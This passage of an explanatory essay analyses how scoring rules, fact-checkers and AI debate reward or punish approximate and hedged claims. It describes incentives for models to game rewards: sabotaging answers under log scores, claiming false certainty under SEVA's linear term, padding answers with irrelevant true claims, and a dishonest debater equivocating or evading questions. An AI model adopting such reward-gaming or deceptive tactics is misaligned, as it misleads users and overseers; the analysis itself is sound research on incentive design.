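|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
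| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 100% | 1 | −1 | 0.20 |

Since p² rises with p, the agent also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct. With a two-point tolerance, the half-informed agent would say "30%" and report 45% confidence, for an expected reward of about 0.20. It can now give its best guess and report its uncertainty, instead of having to bluff or stay silent. An agent that knows nothing about a birthday still gains a tiny amount by naming a date, but only if it reports a confidence of about 1/365.

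The reward is also higher for agents that can tell their good answers from their bad ones. Gneiting and Raftery distinguish calibration from sharpness, which is how concentrated a forecast is. An agent that is right 60% of the time can be calibrated by reporting 60% for every answer, and its average reward is then 0.36. If another agent is also right 60% of the time, but knows that half its answers have a 90% chance of being correct and the other half 30%, its average reward is (0.81 + 0.09)/2 = 0.45.

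Wu and colleagues derive the same reward from confidence targets. In their version, the agent gives an answer and a confidence q, and the system shows the answer only if q is at least the user's target t. They rescale the payments to 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2t − 1 for an abstention, which leaves the rule for when to answer unchanged. If all targets from 0 to 1 are equally likely, the average payment is

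q(2c − 1) + (q − q²) = 2cq − q².

The first part comes from targets below q, where the system shows the answer, and the second from targets above q, where it abstains. Because c is either 0 or 1, this equals c − (q − c)². An RLCR reward is therefore the system's average result across users with every possible tolerance for error.

### Why the score must be bounded

Not every proper score can replace the Brier score in RLCR. The logarithmic score is also strictly proper. It gives log q for a correct answer and log(1 − q) for a wrong one, so a confident error can cost an unlimited amount. If a designer adds 1 for correctness, an honest agent expects

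p + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p).

With natural logarithms, this is −0.19 for an answer with a 50% chance of being correct. An answer that is certainly wrong scores 0 if the agent reports 0% confidence. The agent therefore scores higher by sabotaging its own answer whenever its best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being correct. Raising the bonus for correctness from 1 to 5 lowers this threshold to about 2%, but no finite bonus lowers it to 0.

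Damani and colleagues prove when this can happen. Let S(p, 1) be the penalty for stating confidence p in a correct answer, S(p, 0) the penalty for stating it in a wrong one, and λ the bonus for correctness. A more probable answer never pays less than a less probable one if

S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) ≤ λ for every p.

For the Brier score, the left side is (1 − p)² − p² = 1 − 2p, which is at most 1, so a bonus of 1 is enough. For the logarithmic score, the left side is log((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches 0.

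A designer can keep the logarithm and limit its range. *Calibrated Reasoning* (2025) trains a verifier that rates answers from 0 to 10, and converts each rating v to 0.1 + 0.08v before taking the logarithm. The converted value lies between 0.1 and 0.9, so the penalty is finite. But the conversion changes what the ratings mean. A verifier that thinks an answer has a 70% chance of being correct scores best with a rating of 7.5, and at 90% it scores best with a 10, so someone who reads a 10 as certainty will overestimate the verifier's confidence.

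### A linear term that rewards overconfidence

A formula can reward confidence in correct answers, penalize confidence in wrong ones and still encourage overclaiming. In *SEVA*, Yuan, Nian and colleagues (2026) train a model to judge whether a source supports a claim and to report its confidence. The reward includes what they describe as a calibration term, which adds 0.15 times the stated confidence if the label is right and subtracts 0.10 times the confidence if it is wrong.

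For a label with a probability p of being right, the expected value is

q × (0.15p − 0.10(1 − p)) = q × (0.25p − 0.10).

This is a straight line in q. It rises when p is above 0.4, so the best report is 100%, and falls when p is below 0.4, so the best report is 0%. For a label with a 60% chance of being right, the model scores 0.03 if it reports 60% and 0.05 if it reports 100%.

SEVA chooses between two labels, so the one it rates more likely has at least a 50% chance of being right. If it picks that label, claiming certainty is always the best policy under this term. Making the two weights equal would not fix this, because the expected reward would then rise with stated confidence for every p above 0.5. The penalty has to curve, as the Brier penalty does, so that each further step towards certainty adds more to it than the last. The term is a small part of SEVA's total reward, and training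 may not reach the optimum, but the term still pushes the model towards overconfidence.

### Calibration inherits the label

In all of these formulas, c is the verifier's verdict, which can differ from the truth. Damani and colleagues prove their result for any yes/no correctness signal, even an inaccurate one. In *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026), too, a strictly proper rule rewards an agent most for reporting the expected value of the verifier's correctness score. An agent trained this way learns to predict whether the verifier will accept its answer.

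Suppose a better-informed agent is 95% sure the drug's true cut is within two points of 30%. The claim "about 30%" is 95% likely to be true. But if the verifier rejects nearly all approximations, the claim may have only a 2% chance of passing, and the agent earns the highest reward by reporting 2% confidence. That report is perfectly calibrated to the verifier's verdicts, but it will mislead a reader into concluding that the claim is almost certainly false.

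The agent also has little reason to make the approximate claim. At 2% confidence, "about 30%" has an expected reward of 0.0004, while "29%" has one of 0.0625 if the agent gives it a 25% chance of being exactly right. A proper score still gives the agent an incentive to choose a falsely precise answer, even though it removes the incentive to overstate confidence in that answer.

For verifier errors that the agent cannot predict, the size of the distortion is easy to calculate. If the agent believes its claim with probability p, the chance that the verifier accepts it is

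(false positive rate) + J × p,

where J is 1 minus the two error rates, as before. With the error rates of the AI judge in Gupta and Joshi's survey (33.6% and 16.2%), an agent would learn to report about 84% when it is certain that it is right and 34% when it is certain that it is wrong. A developer who knows both rates can reverse the formula and recover p. This correction fails if the verifier rejects some kinds of claim much more often than others, as a strict verifier does with approximations.

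An ordinary calibration test won't reveal the problem if it uses the same verifier. In the 2% example, the verifier would accept about 2% of such claims, as the agent predicted. Someone has to compare the stated confidence with a better standard of truth.

Damani and colleagues' experiments show how much a model's training depends on the way its answers are labelled. For one set of factual questions, they counted an answer as correct only if its text exactly matched the reference, so the confidence their model learned includes its chance of matching the wording. For mathematics, they found that verifier errors could make training unstable, and they kept only problems with numerical answers, which a program can check almost perfectly. This is sensible for mathematics, but it excludes the claims whose labels are most doubtful.

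A developer sometimes wants a prediction of the verdict. If a program has to pass a fixed set of tests before release, the chance that it will pass is useful to know. But it is a mistake to present that number to a reader as the chance that a claim is true.

### Scores that measure distance

A graded verifier can score how far "30%" is from the reference instead of accepting or rejecting it. The simplest penalty is the absolute error, the size of the difference between the answer and the true value. Under this penalty, the best answer is the median of the agent's beliefs, the value that the truth is as likely to exceed as to fall below (Gneiting, 2009, *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*). For the half-informed agent this is 32%, with a 46% chance that the true cut is lower and a 45% chance that it is higher. The agent expects "32%" to be off by 3.85 points on average, "30%" by 4.19 and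 "25%" by 7.65. If the penalty were the squared error, the best answer would be the mean, 32.65%.

Gneiting shows in a simulation how misleading such scores can be when forecasters don't know which one applies. Three forecasters predict a volatile asset price. A statistician knows how the simulation generates prices and reports the true mean each day, an optimist always says 5, and a pessimist always says 0.05. The statistician wins on squared error, but the pessimist narrowly wins on absolute error, at 0.96 against 0.97. When the statistician knows that absolute error is the score, she reports the median instead and her error falls to 0.86. The pessimist also wins easily when the score divides the error by the true price, because a forecast below the true price can't be off by more than 100%, while a forecast above it can be off by far more. Gneiting concludes that whoever asks for a forecast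 should either disclose the scoring formula or say which quantity they want, such as the mean or the median. The same advice applies to a question that asks an AI system for its "best estimate".

Absolute error ignores confidence. An agent that is certain of 32% and one that considers everything from 25% to 41% possible give the same answer and get the same score. The continuous ranked probability score corrects this by asking for the agent's whole distribution. For each number z, the agent's distribution implies a probability F(z) that the true value is at most z. The score takes the Brier penalty for each of these yes/no questions and adds them up over all z:

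penalty = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz,

where y is the true value and 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if y is at most z and 0 otherwise. The half-informed agent gives a 55% chance that the cut is at most 32%. If the true cut is 29%, the answer to that question is yes, and its penalty is (0.55 − 1)², or about 0.20.

*Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) describes the score as strictly proper, so the agent does best by reporting its real distribution. Gneiting notes in a set of slides that the penalty for reporting a single value as certain is the absolute error, so the two kinds of answer are directly comparable. By the half-informed agent's own beliefs, answering "32%" has an expected penalty of 3.85, while reporting the full distribution has one of 2.64, so admitting its uncertainty reduces the expected penalty by almost a third. However, people rarely answer questions with a full distribution. To score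 "about 30%", somebody would have to decide which distribution those words describe, and the agent's reward would depend on that decision.

A range is closer to ordinary speech. Gneiting and Raftery propose an interval score, which adds the width of a range to a penalty for missing the true value. For a range from l to u that should contain the true value with probability 1 − α, the penalty is

(u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from the range to the true value),

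and the distance is 0 if the value lies inside the range. For an 80% range, α is 0.2, so each point of distance costs 10.

The half-informed agent gives a 10% chance that the cut is below 28% and a 10% chance that it is above 39%, so its honest 80% range is 28% to 39%, which is 11 points wide. If the true cut is 29%, the penalty is 11. If it is 25%, the penalty is 11 + 10 × 3 = 41.

| Stated 80% range | Penalty if the true cut is 29% | Expected penalty by the agent's beliefs |
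|---|---|---|
| 28% to 39% | 11 | 15.5 |
| 30% to 32% | 12 | 32.2 |
| 25% to 41% | 16 | 16 |
| 0% to 100% | 100 | 100 |

The honest range has the lowest expected penalty. The penalty is higher for a falsely precise range, because the agent expects it to miss often and by a lot, and for "0% to 100%", because it is so wide. Of the scores here, this one comes closest to rewarding an honest approximation, but it tests only one level of confidence. Two agents with the same 80% range get the same score, even if one thinks the drug might have had no effect and the other has ruled that out.

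Distance scores also ignore the direction of an effect unless a designer adds a separate check. If a drug raised deaths by 1%, the claim that it cut them by 1% is off by two percentage points. A claim that a drug cut deaths by 31% when it cut them by 29% is off by the same amount, although it has the direction right. And all three scores need a numerical reference, so none of them can grade a claim such as "the drug probably cut deaths".

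## Fact-checking with two labels and with more

Most of what AI systems write is running text, so a checker has to find the claims before it can score them. It can drop approximations and hedges at that stage, before it looks at any evidence.

### How the automatic pipeline works

Many automatic fact-checkers follow the pattern that Min and colleagues used for biographies. A language model splits the answer into atomic claims. The tool searches the web, Wikipedia or a fixed set of documents for evidence on each claim, and a model labels the claim supported or not. The answer's precision is the fraction of its claims that are supported.

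Suppose the drug's trial report also shows that 80% of patients had no side effects, and an AI system writes, "In a trial, the drug probably cut deaths by about 30%, and most patients had no side effects." This is a fair summary, but a careless extractor could turn it into these four claims.

| Extracted claim | Words lost | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A trial tested the drug | None | Supported |
| The drug cut deaths | "Probably" | Supported |
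| The drug cut deaths by 30% | "Probably", "about" | Not supported |
| Patients had no side effects | "Most" | Not supported |

The fair summary scores 50%. It would still score 50% if the system had written "by half" instead of "about 30%", because the third claim fails either way. With an extractor that kept "about" and "most", the fair summary would score 100% and the exaggerated one 75%.

The word "probably" can also exclude a claim from scoring. VeriScore, a widely used checker, extracts only claims it classifies as verifiable. If such a tool classifies "the drug probably cut deaths" as unverifiable, the sentence adds nothing to S or T and doesn't affect the writer's score.

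Extraction prompts can encourage these losses. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) had a language model split answers into claims and fill in missing context. The model then checked each claim and revised it to be concrete and objectively verifiable. This makes claims easier to check, but a model given such an instruction might well delete a word like "probably".

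Showing the checker the whole answer would restore the lost words, but it can do more harm than good. When Niwa and colleagues added the question and the full answer to the prompt, the share of claims that one small open model labelled supported rose from 54% to 93%, although the prompt told it to judge only the target claim. All four open models tested performed much worse. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Sonnet 5 changed far less, so this may be mainly a weakness of small models.

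To avoid most of the splitting, the tool in *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) checks simple sentences whole. It splits a sentence only if the sentence links many things in a long chain or contains unconnected parts. The model that checks the parts still sees the full sentence, including its quantities and qualifications. However, one refuted part makes the whole sentence count as refuted, so "by half" would get the sentence refuted even if everything else in it were true.

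### How the split changes the score

The score for a whole answer also depends on how it is divided, as partial credit for "by half" did. Suppose an answer has three sentences and its only mistake is "by half". A tool that checks whole sentences would score it 67% (two of three supported), while one that splits each sentence into four claims would score it 92% (11 of 12).

Existing tools differ widely in how many units they check per answer. On answers averaging 465 words, Wang and colleagues counted 94 claims per answer for SAFE, 34 for VeriScore and 17 for FastFact. ElementCheck checked about 18 sentences per answer. A score of 90% from one of these tools is therefore not comparable with 90% from another.

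Even a single tool can split the same text into different claims from one run to the next. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, ran VeriScore twice on the same answers and got identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them. Some lists also contained near-duplicates. From one biography, the tool twice extracted the claim that the subject was a community leader, in trivially different words, and counted both as supported.

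### What the October 2026 audit found

Amatya and colleagues tested whether five published training methods make models more factual, and they needed to know how far to trust VeriScore's labels. Two of them independently judged 300 claims without seeing the tool's labels. For each claim, they saw the original sentence and up to ten web search results.

The annotators marked a claim as supported only if the evidence stated or clearly implied every part of it, including names, dates, numbers and places. If the evidence contradicted any part, they marked the claim as not supported. If the evidence covered only part of the claim, they chose "cannot tell", which counted as unsupported in the comparison with VeriScore.

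On the 203 claims where the two annotators agreed with each other, they upheld 97% of VeriScore's acceptances but only 65% of its rejections. These percentages imply about 4 mistaken acceptances and 28 mistaken rejections. Rule-based maths checkers also rarely accept wrong answers but reject many correct ones.

These errors could change a score considerably. Suppose VeriScore accepts 35 of an answer's 100 claims. At the audit's error rates, about 34 of those would be supported, as would about 23 of the 65 rejected claims, so the true score would be about 57%. This is only an illustration, because the audit sample was not random and the rates leave out claims the annotators disagreed on. But it supports Amatya and colleagues' view that the tool's precision scores are, if anything, too low.

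Amatya and colleagues do not count how many of the disputed labels were near misses, and their rule would keep many near misses out of that group. If the evidence gives 29% and the claim is "by half", the annotators also reject the claim, so VeriScore's rejection counts as correct. If VeriScore rejected "about 30%", that rejection would be disputed only if the annotators thought 29% clearly implied the claim. The annotators could accept or reject a bare "30%". The 65% therefore shows that the tool often misses support that meets a strict standard, but it doesn't measure how often honest approximations fail that standard.

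The annotators disagreed on 22% of the claims that both had judged for web support, even after "cannot tell" and "not supported" were merged into one label. Some of these claims may be near misses.

The choice of evidence can matter more than any of this. When Amatya and colleagues rechecked biographies against each subject's Wikipedia article instead of the web, precision fell by about 20 percentage points for all the models that wrote long answers. The article passages supported only two fifths of the claims that web search had supported. The tool gives the same label to false claims and to true claims it can't find evidence for, so an honest agent that knows an obscure fact scores better by leaving it out.

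### Important claims and unsettled ones

S/T gives every claim the same weight. A mistake about a drug's manufacturer lowers the score as much as a mistake about whether the drug works. JSFactCheckBench, a benchmark by Niwa and colleagues, addresses this by labelling the importance of each claim. It contains 1,913 claims from AI answers to 85 questions about misleading information on Japanese social media. For the question "Is it free to call an ambulance in Japan?", a claim about the ambulance charge is labelled main, while one about hospital fees is labelled supplementary.

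Only a quarter of the claims were main claims, so overall accuracy mostly reflects the supplementary ones. All six models that Niwa and colleagues tested as fact-checkers were less accurate on the main claims, by 4 to 12 percentage points, although the gap was statistically significant for only three. Sonnet 5 had the highest overall accuracy, at 74.6%, but its accuracy on main claims was 67.0%, the lowest of the four best models.

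These labels describe how important a claim is to the question, not how serious an error is. If the question is what the drug did to deaths, "by half" and "raised deaths" are both main claims and both false. The annotators also marked the smallest piece of text that would have to change to correct a false claim, which would be "half" in the first and "raised" in the second. A reader can see from this what went wrong, but a program would still need a rule for how much each error matters.

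JSFactCheckBench also treats vagueness differently from falsehood. A claim that the government spends "a large budget" on scholarships is unevaluable because it sets no standard for "large". Annotators can check the claim if it includes a figure. "The drug cut deaths substantially" would probably be unevaluable too. Niwa and colleagues excluded unevaluable claims when they scored the models.

The benchmark uses three labels for the remaining claims: supported, refuted and not enough information. The annotators labeled 250 claims "refuted" and 559 "not enough information". A two-label checker would label all 809 "not supported", and a reader who took that to mean "false" would be wrong about 69% of them.

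Three labels are more informative, but existing tools assign them less accurately. Wang and colleagues compared three tools on the same 2,468 sentences, each running on GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from 2024. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a tool's accuracy on each label. Guessing gives 0.50 with two labels and 0.33 with three, so the table also shows the scores rescaled, with 0 as guessing and 1 as perfect.

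| Tool | Two labels | Three labels | Two labels, rescaled | Three labels, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| FastFact | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| ElementCheck | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.36 |

Part of the drop comes from having more ways to guess wrong, but the rescaled scores also fall. The tools are worse at telling a contradicted claim from an unsettled one than at recognising support, which is a reason to distrust their individual "refuted" verdicts. It is a weak argument for merging the labels, though, because a designer can combine "refuted" and "not enough information" afterwards but can't separate them once a tool has merged them.

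### Scales with a middle

The label "not enough information" describes the state of the evidence, so it doesn't help with "by half", which the trial report plainly contradicts. Some fact-checkers rate partly right claims on a scale of truth. The best-known scale is used by PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation. *Towards Automated Fact-Checking of Real-World Claims* (Sahitaj, Maab and colleagues, 2025) lists its six ratings.

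| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| True | Accurate, with nothing significant missing |
| Mostly true | Accurate, but needs clarification or more information |
| Half true | Partly accurate, but omits important details or context |
| Mostly false | Has some truth in it, but ignores critical facts |
| False | Not accurate |
| Pants on Fire | Not accurate, and ridiculous |

The middle ratings mainly concern what a speaker left out. "The drug cut deaths by 29%" might be only mostly true if the speaker doesn't mention that 90% of untreated patients survived. The scale has no obvious place for a claim that gets the size of an effect wrong. If the true figure is 29%, "The drug cut deaths by half" could be rated half true because it is partly accurate, mostly false because it contains some truth, or false because it is not accurate. The scale has no obvious place for hedges either, since none of its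 definitions covers the speaker's confidence.

Sahitaj and colleagues tested how well language models could predict these ratings on 17,856 claims that PolitiFact checked between 2007 and January 2024. They counted "Pants on Fire" as false, which left five labels, and then merged the five labels into three and into two. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B with web search results performed best.

| Number of labels | Accuracy | Accuracy from guessing | Rescaled accuracy |
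|---|---|---|---|
| Five | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Three | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| Two | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.47 |

The model was clearly worse at finer distinctions, even after the adjustment for guessing. But plain accuracy is a harsh way to score predictions on a scale, because it counts "mostly true" for a true claim as just as wrong as "false". This is the same all-or-nothing grading that penalizes approximate claims, and it may make the five-label result look worse than it is. The model is also fairly old. More recently, Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* described a test in which 15 models had to choose among all six ratings for more than 6,000 PolitiFact claims.

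Merging the labels also requires deciding where half-true claims go. Sahitaj and colleagues counted them as true, which put 53% of all claims under the true label. Counting them as false would have reduced that to 33%. A model rewarded under their version would receive full reward for a half-true statement that omits important details.

A continuous scale avoids choosing a fixed number of labels. In *How Grounded is Wikipedia?*, Walden, Ricci and colleagues (2025) scored how well sources supported claims in biographical articles, from −1 for refuted to 1 for fully supported. Two people scored each of 160 claims in a pilot, and their agreement was 0.54 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. An AI model then scored about 150,000 claims, and most scores were close to either 0 or 1.

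The clustering suggests that using only two labels loses little information when claims are simple facts about people's lives. Walden and colleagues chose biographies partly because biographies contain more straightforward facts than other subjects, so the middle of the scale might matter more for medicine or economics.

This scale measures support, though, and a claim can be close to the truth without being supported. The trial report refutes "by half", so the claim could score −1 even though it gets the direction of the effect right. "The drug cut deaths" might score 0.5 if the only source were a small trial. A support scale might therefore give some partial credit to an agent with weak evidence but would give little to one that exaggerates.

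Another problem with support scores is how to combine them when one claim depends on another. Walden and colleagues tried both averaging and multiplying the scores along such a chain. If a summary depends on three statements with support of 0.8 each, the average is 0.8 but the product is 0.51. Multiplying is more cautious, and it reflects how small weaknesses add up when people reason from claims that are only good enough.

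Many systems turn a graded score into a yes/no decision. In Jia, Kamboj and colleagues' *Nomad* (2026), a system that searches document collections for new insights, one AI agent proposes an insight and another checks the evidence and scores the insight. If the score is high enough, the insight goes into a report. Otherwise, the first agent receives the checker's comments and can revise the claim. An agent that wrote "by half" could then correct it to "by 29%", which seems more useful than partial credit or a bare rejection.

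### Whether middle labels inform or shelter

A middle label such as "half true" can at least show readers that they should read the explanation, which neither "true" nor "false" does. If a checker calls "the drug cut deaths by half" false and says no more, some readers will conclude that the drug doesn't work, while if the checker calls it true, others will expect a larger benefit than they'll get.

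The objection is that a middle label can protect the person who assigns it from being proved wrong. A checker who labels a true claim "false" has made an obvious mistake, but hardly anyone can prove that a claim is mostly false rather than half true. A checker can therefore use the middle label to avoid offending a politician, and a model can use it to avoid a penalty. Min and colleagues rejected "partial support" for a related reason, that it was too subjective.

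The agreement figures don't clearly favour either approach. Amatya and colleagues' annotators had a kappa of 0.50 with only two labels, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Walden and colleagues' annotators reached a slightly higher 0.54 on a continuous scale. The comparison is rough because the statistics and the claims differ, but it gives no reason to think that two labels remove disagreement. People still have to judge whether 29% "clearly implies" about 30%, and a two-label verdict doesn't show that they made that judgement.

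Agreement between annotators seems to depend heavily on how much evidence they have to interpret. Niwa and colleagues gave two new annotators the exact passage behind the original verdict for each of 50 claims. With more than two labels to choose from, both matched the original label on 94% of the claims. Amatya and colleagues' annotators had to work from up to ten search results. This suggests settling which evidence annotators use before attributing their disagreement to the label scale.

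A middle label is easiest to defend when it comes with a specific reason. "Half true: the direction is right, but the cut was 29%" gives readers a reason they can check, while "half true" alone could mean a wrong number, a missing caveat or a disagreement among sources. Sahitaj and colleagues found no measurable difference in the quality of models' written explanations whether the models chose from two, three or five labels, so asking for a finer rating doesn't seem to make the explanation worse.

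### Separate scores for accuracy and uncertainty

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, usually explains its verdicts without giving a rating at all. For its test of AI chatbots it uses several scores. In Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), its staff describe asking leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks and annotating the answers by hand. They used five criteria:

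- factuality, including whether the answer represents the evidence correctly
- transparency, including whether it communicates uncertainty and cites good sources
- timeliness
- consistency over time and across different wordings of a question
- civic responsibility, such as balance on politically important questions.

Scoring factuality and transparency separately lets a checker reward a hedge without excusing an error. "About 30%, though I'm recalling this from memory" could do well on both. "Possibly by half" would lose marks for factuality but might earn some for transparency, while "definitely by half" would do badly on both. A single true/false verdict would give the last two answers the same score.

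In the first results, many answers were accurate, but several chatbots presented rules that applied in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. Such an answer is true only for some readers, and a few words about its scope would correct it. Full Fact also found chatbots presenting outdated information as current.

The design has its own weaknesses. Someone has to decide how much uncertainty an answer should express, and a chatbot that hedged everything could look transparent unless the annotators also penalized needless hedging. Annotating by hand is slow, and 22 questions are too few to train a model on. The charity Full Fact promises in *A benchmark for AI to build trust* to publish its results in full, so readers can at least decide for themselves which criteria matter most.

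Averaging the scores would undo much of the benefit. In *Evaluating free AI chatbots on civic and human rights topics*, experts rated each chatbot paragraph from 1 to 5 for factuality and three other qualities, including balance and tone, and calculated an overall average. A paragraph that scored 2 for factuality and 5 for everything else would average 4.25, which looks excellent.

### What a writer gains under each scheme

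Suppose a writer has made T claims, of which S are supported, and is considering another that has a probability p of passing. Adding the claim raises the writer's expected precision, from S/T to (S + p)/(T + 1), exactly when p is greater than S/T. A writer with perfect precision should therefore leave out anything it isn't certain of. One model in Amatya and colleagues' study answered requests for biographies in about three words. It averaged only 0.4 supported claims per answer and still had the highest precision.

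To discourage this, VeriScore also sets a target of K supported claims. An answer's recall is S/K, up to a maximum of 1, and its final score, F1, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Below the target, this simplifies to

F1 = 2S/(T + K).

Adding a claim now raises the score whenever p is greater than S/(T + K), which is half the current score. The untrained model in the study averaged 0.37 on biographies. A writer with that score would gain from adding any claim with more than about a 19% chance of passing, so the scoring rule that discourages silence also gives the writer an incentive to guess.

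The size of the target, K, can also decide which writer scores higher. Suppose a careful writer makes 5 claims, all supported, and a guesser makes 30, half of them supported. The guesser wins by 0.60 to 0.40 when K is 20, but the careful writer wins by 1.00 to 0.67 when K is 5. Both values of K are realistic. K is usually the median number of claims among the models in a comparison, and for biographies Amatya and colleagues got values from 5 to 29, depending on which models they included.

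A writer can also reach the target with true but irrelevant claims. One model had no information about the garden designer Diego Suarez, so it explained that garden designers plan gardens and consider the climate. Nearly all the claims in this answer were supported, and it scored 0.93 on a version of precision used as a training reward. Filtering out irrelevant claims lowered precision on biographies by 4 to 7 percentage points for models that wrote long answers. But the audit confirmed only 55% of the filter's decisions to remove a claim, so the filter probably removes relevant claims too.

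| Scheme | Rounding | Hedging | Omitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Helps if the tool keeps "about" | Helps if the tool skips hedged claims that would fail | Helps for any claim less likely to pass than the current score |
| F1 with a target | Helps if the tool keeps "about" | A skipped claim doesn't count towards the target | Helps only if the claim's chance is below half the current score |
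| PolitiFact's ratings | Usually harmless | Earns no separate credit | Lowers the rating if the detail is important |
| Support from −1 to 1 | Helps if the evidence fits the rounded figure | A weaker claim is easier to support | Nothing to score |
| Full Fact's criteria | Harmless if the answer represents the evidence correctly | Can earn credit for transparency | Missing caveats count against the answer |

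The half-informed agent from the discussion of scoring gave "about 30%" a 45% chance of being within two points of the truth, but gave exactly 30% only a 9% chance. Suppose its answer has an F1 of 0.6, so that a new claim needs a 30% chance of passing. The agent should then include the figure if the tool keeps "about" and allows two points of error, but leave it out if the tool deletes "about" and requires an exact match. If the answer is scored on precision instead and its current score is 60%, the agent should leave the figure out whatever the tool does with "about". When it leaves the figure out, it would still write "the drug cut deaths", which it is sure of, but the reader would not learn by how much.

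## Debate before a judge who picks a winner

When a fact-checker splits an answer into claims and checks them all, one mistaken verdict changes only part of the score. In a debate between two AI systems, the judge may examine only one claim, and whoever wins on that claim wins the debate. An honest debater can therefore lose the whole debate because the judge rejects an approximately true claim such as "about 30%".

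### How a dispute narrows to one claim

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates that a team at OpenAI ran in the second half of 2019, with people playing the AI systems. One debater honestly defended the right answer to a tricky physics question, while the other defended a clearly worse answer by any means. A judge who didn't know the physics then tried to pick the right answer. The team wanted judges to succeed more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes.

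Free-form debates didn't work reliably, even with clever judges who spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater could ignore awkward questions, pretend not to understand them or change the subject. The team therefore made the debates recursive, so that each round is a smaller debate about one part of the previous round.

1. Both debaters give an answer and the claims that support it.
2. Each debater adds objections to the other's claims.
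3. One claim, together with the objection to it, becomes the subject of the next round.
4. The rounds continue until no objection is left or the debate reaches a depth limit.
5. The judge decides who won the last round, and that debater wins the whole debate.

Suppose the debaters disagree about whether the drug cut deaths by 29%. The honest debater's supporting claims are that 10% of untreated patients died, that 7.1% of treated patients died, and that 7.1 is 29% less than 10. If the opponent objects to the second claim, the judge only has to look up one number in the trial report. But the judge sees little of the rest of the argument, so a debater who wrote "7%" could lose to the objection "it was 7.1%", even if the difference doesn't matter to the original question.

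### Ambiguous claims and cross-examination

Recursion made another problem, ambiguous wording, worse. In one of the team's examples, the dishonest debater says that there are five prime numbers up to 10, when there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). It supports this by claiming that there are three primes between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. If the honest debater challenges the first claim, the dishonest one lists 2, 3 and 5, and if the second is challenged, it lists 5 and 7. Each claim is true if "between" includes the endpoints, but the total then counts 5 twice.

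The general trick is to use a claim X with two meanings. In one sense X is true but doesn't support the conclusion, and in the other it supports the conclusion but is false. The dishonest debater uses the first sense when the opponent attacks X, and the second when the opponent attacks the step from X to the conclusion.

Debaters can abuse approximate claims in the same way. Suppose a hospital will adopt the drug only if it averts at least 30 deaths among 1,000 patients, and it actually averts 29. A debater could argue that the drug cuts deaths by about 30%, so it averts 30 deaths and meets the requirement. If challenged, the debater can defend the first step by saying that 29% is about 30%, and the second by treating the figure as exactly 30%.

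The judge can't simply rule against anyone who is ambiguous, because honest debaters will be ambiguous too. The team's debaters often had to explain an unfamiliar idea in 250 characters. In a debate about an iceberg with an air bubble inside it, "the displacement due to the iceberg" could refer to the ice alone or to the ice and the air. The outcome could depend on which one the debater meant, and the debater had little room to explain the difference.

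Barnes and colleagues propose cross-examination as a remedy. Each time an AI debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of the debater. The opponent can later question that copy, which has not seen what was said afterwards, and quote its answers to the judge. In the primes example, the honest debater asks what "between 5 and 10" means. The copy answers that it means more than 5 and at most 10. The only prime in that range is 7, so the second claim is false. If the copy had included 5, the honest debater would have objected that the two ranges overlap.

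In the drug example, the opponent could ask for the smallest cut that counts as "about 30%". If the debater answers 28%, the step to 30 averted deaths fails, and if the debater answers 30%, the claim about the drug is false. Cross-examination therefore makes the debater choose a tolerance for the claim without knowing which step the opponent will attack.

The team found the method promising in several practical examples. In the mathematical model of debate, it extends the questions debate can settle from PSPACE (problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory) to NEXP, which includes problems whose solutions may be far too long for the judge to read. That result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

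A debater might also evade questions, for example by saying they are badly framed. The honest debater can show the judge these evasions, but Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that some mixture of evasion and inconsistency may still defeat the method. They suspect that the game has no stable solution, because it rewards debaters for being unpredictable to one copy of themselves while coordinating with the others. People can't be copied, so the human experiments needed substitutes, such as replaying the debate from an earlier round.

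Vague claims could also hurt a debater who makes them honestly. If two copies of an honest debater are asked for the smallest cut that counts as "about 30%", one might say 27% and the other 28%. Even if the argument doesn't depend on the difference, an opponent could present it to the judge as a contradiction.

### Asking which answer is better

Cross-examination can clarify what a claim means, but the judge may still not know whether to call it true. *Debate update*, a later report by Barnes and Christiano, gives the example "The King of France is bald", which is hard to call true or false because France has no king. In their debates, the judge therefore decides which of two answers to a question is better. This is close to the original proposal by Irving and colleagues, in which the judge picks the debater who gave "the most true, useful information".

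A judge who only has to pick the more accurate of two answers doesn't need a fixed tolerance for error. Suppose a treatment cut deaths by 29%. The judge should prefer "cut deaths by about 30%" to "cut deaths by half", and either of those to "raised deaths". But only the winner is rewarded, so an answer's reward depends on its opponent. "By half" earns full reward against "raised deaths" and nothing against "about 30%". An honest "about 30%" also earns nothing against "29%", although it is only one point off.

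Picking a winner also rewards overclaiming. Barnes and Christiano consider a claim that has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98%, and the dishonest one says 99.99%. Whenever the claim turns out true, the dishonest debater's number was closer, so that debater wins 98% of the time. False precision can win in the same way. Suppose a debater thinks there is a 60% chance that the cut was exactly 29% and is certain that it was between 28% and 30%. If the judge prefers the more exact of two correct answers, "29%" will beat "28% to 30%" in 60% of debates. Barnes and Christiano propose scoring stated probabilities with a proper scoring rule and training debaters to maximize that score instead of their chance of winning.

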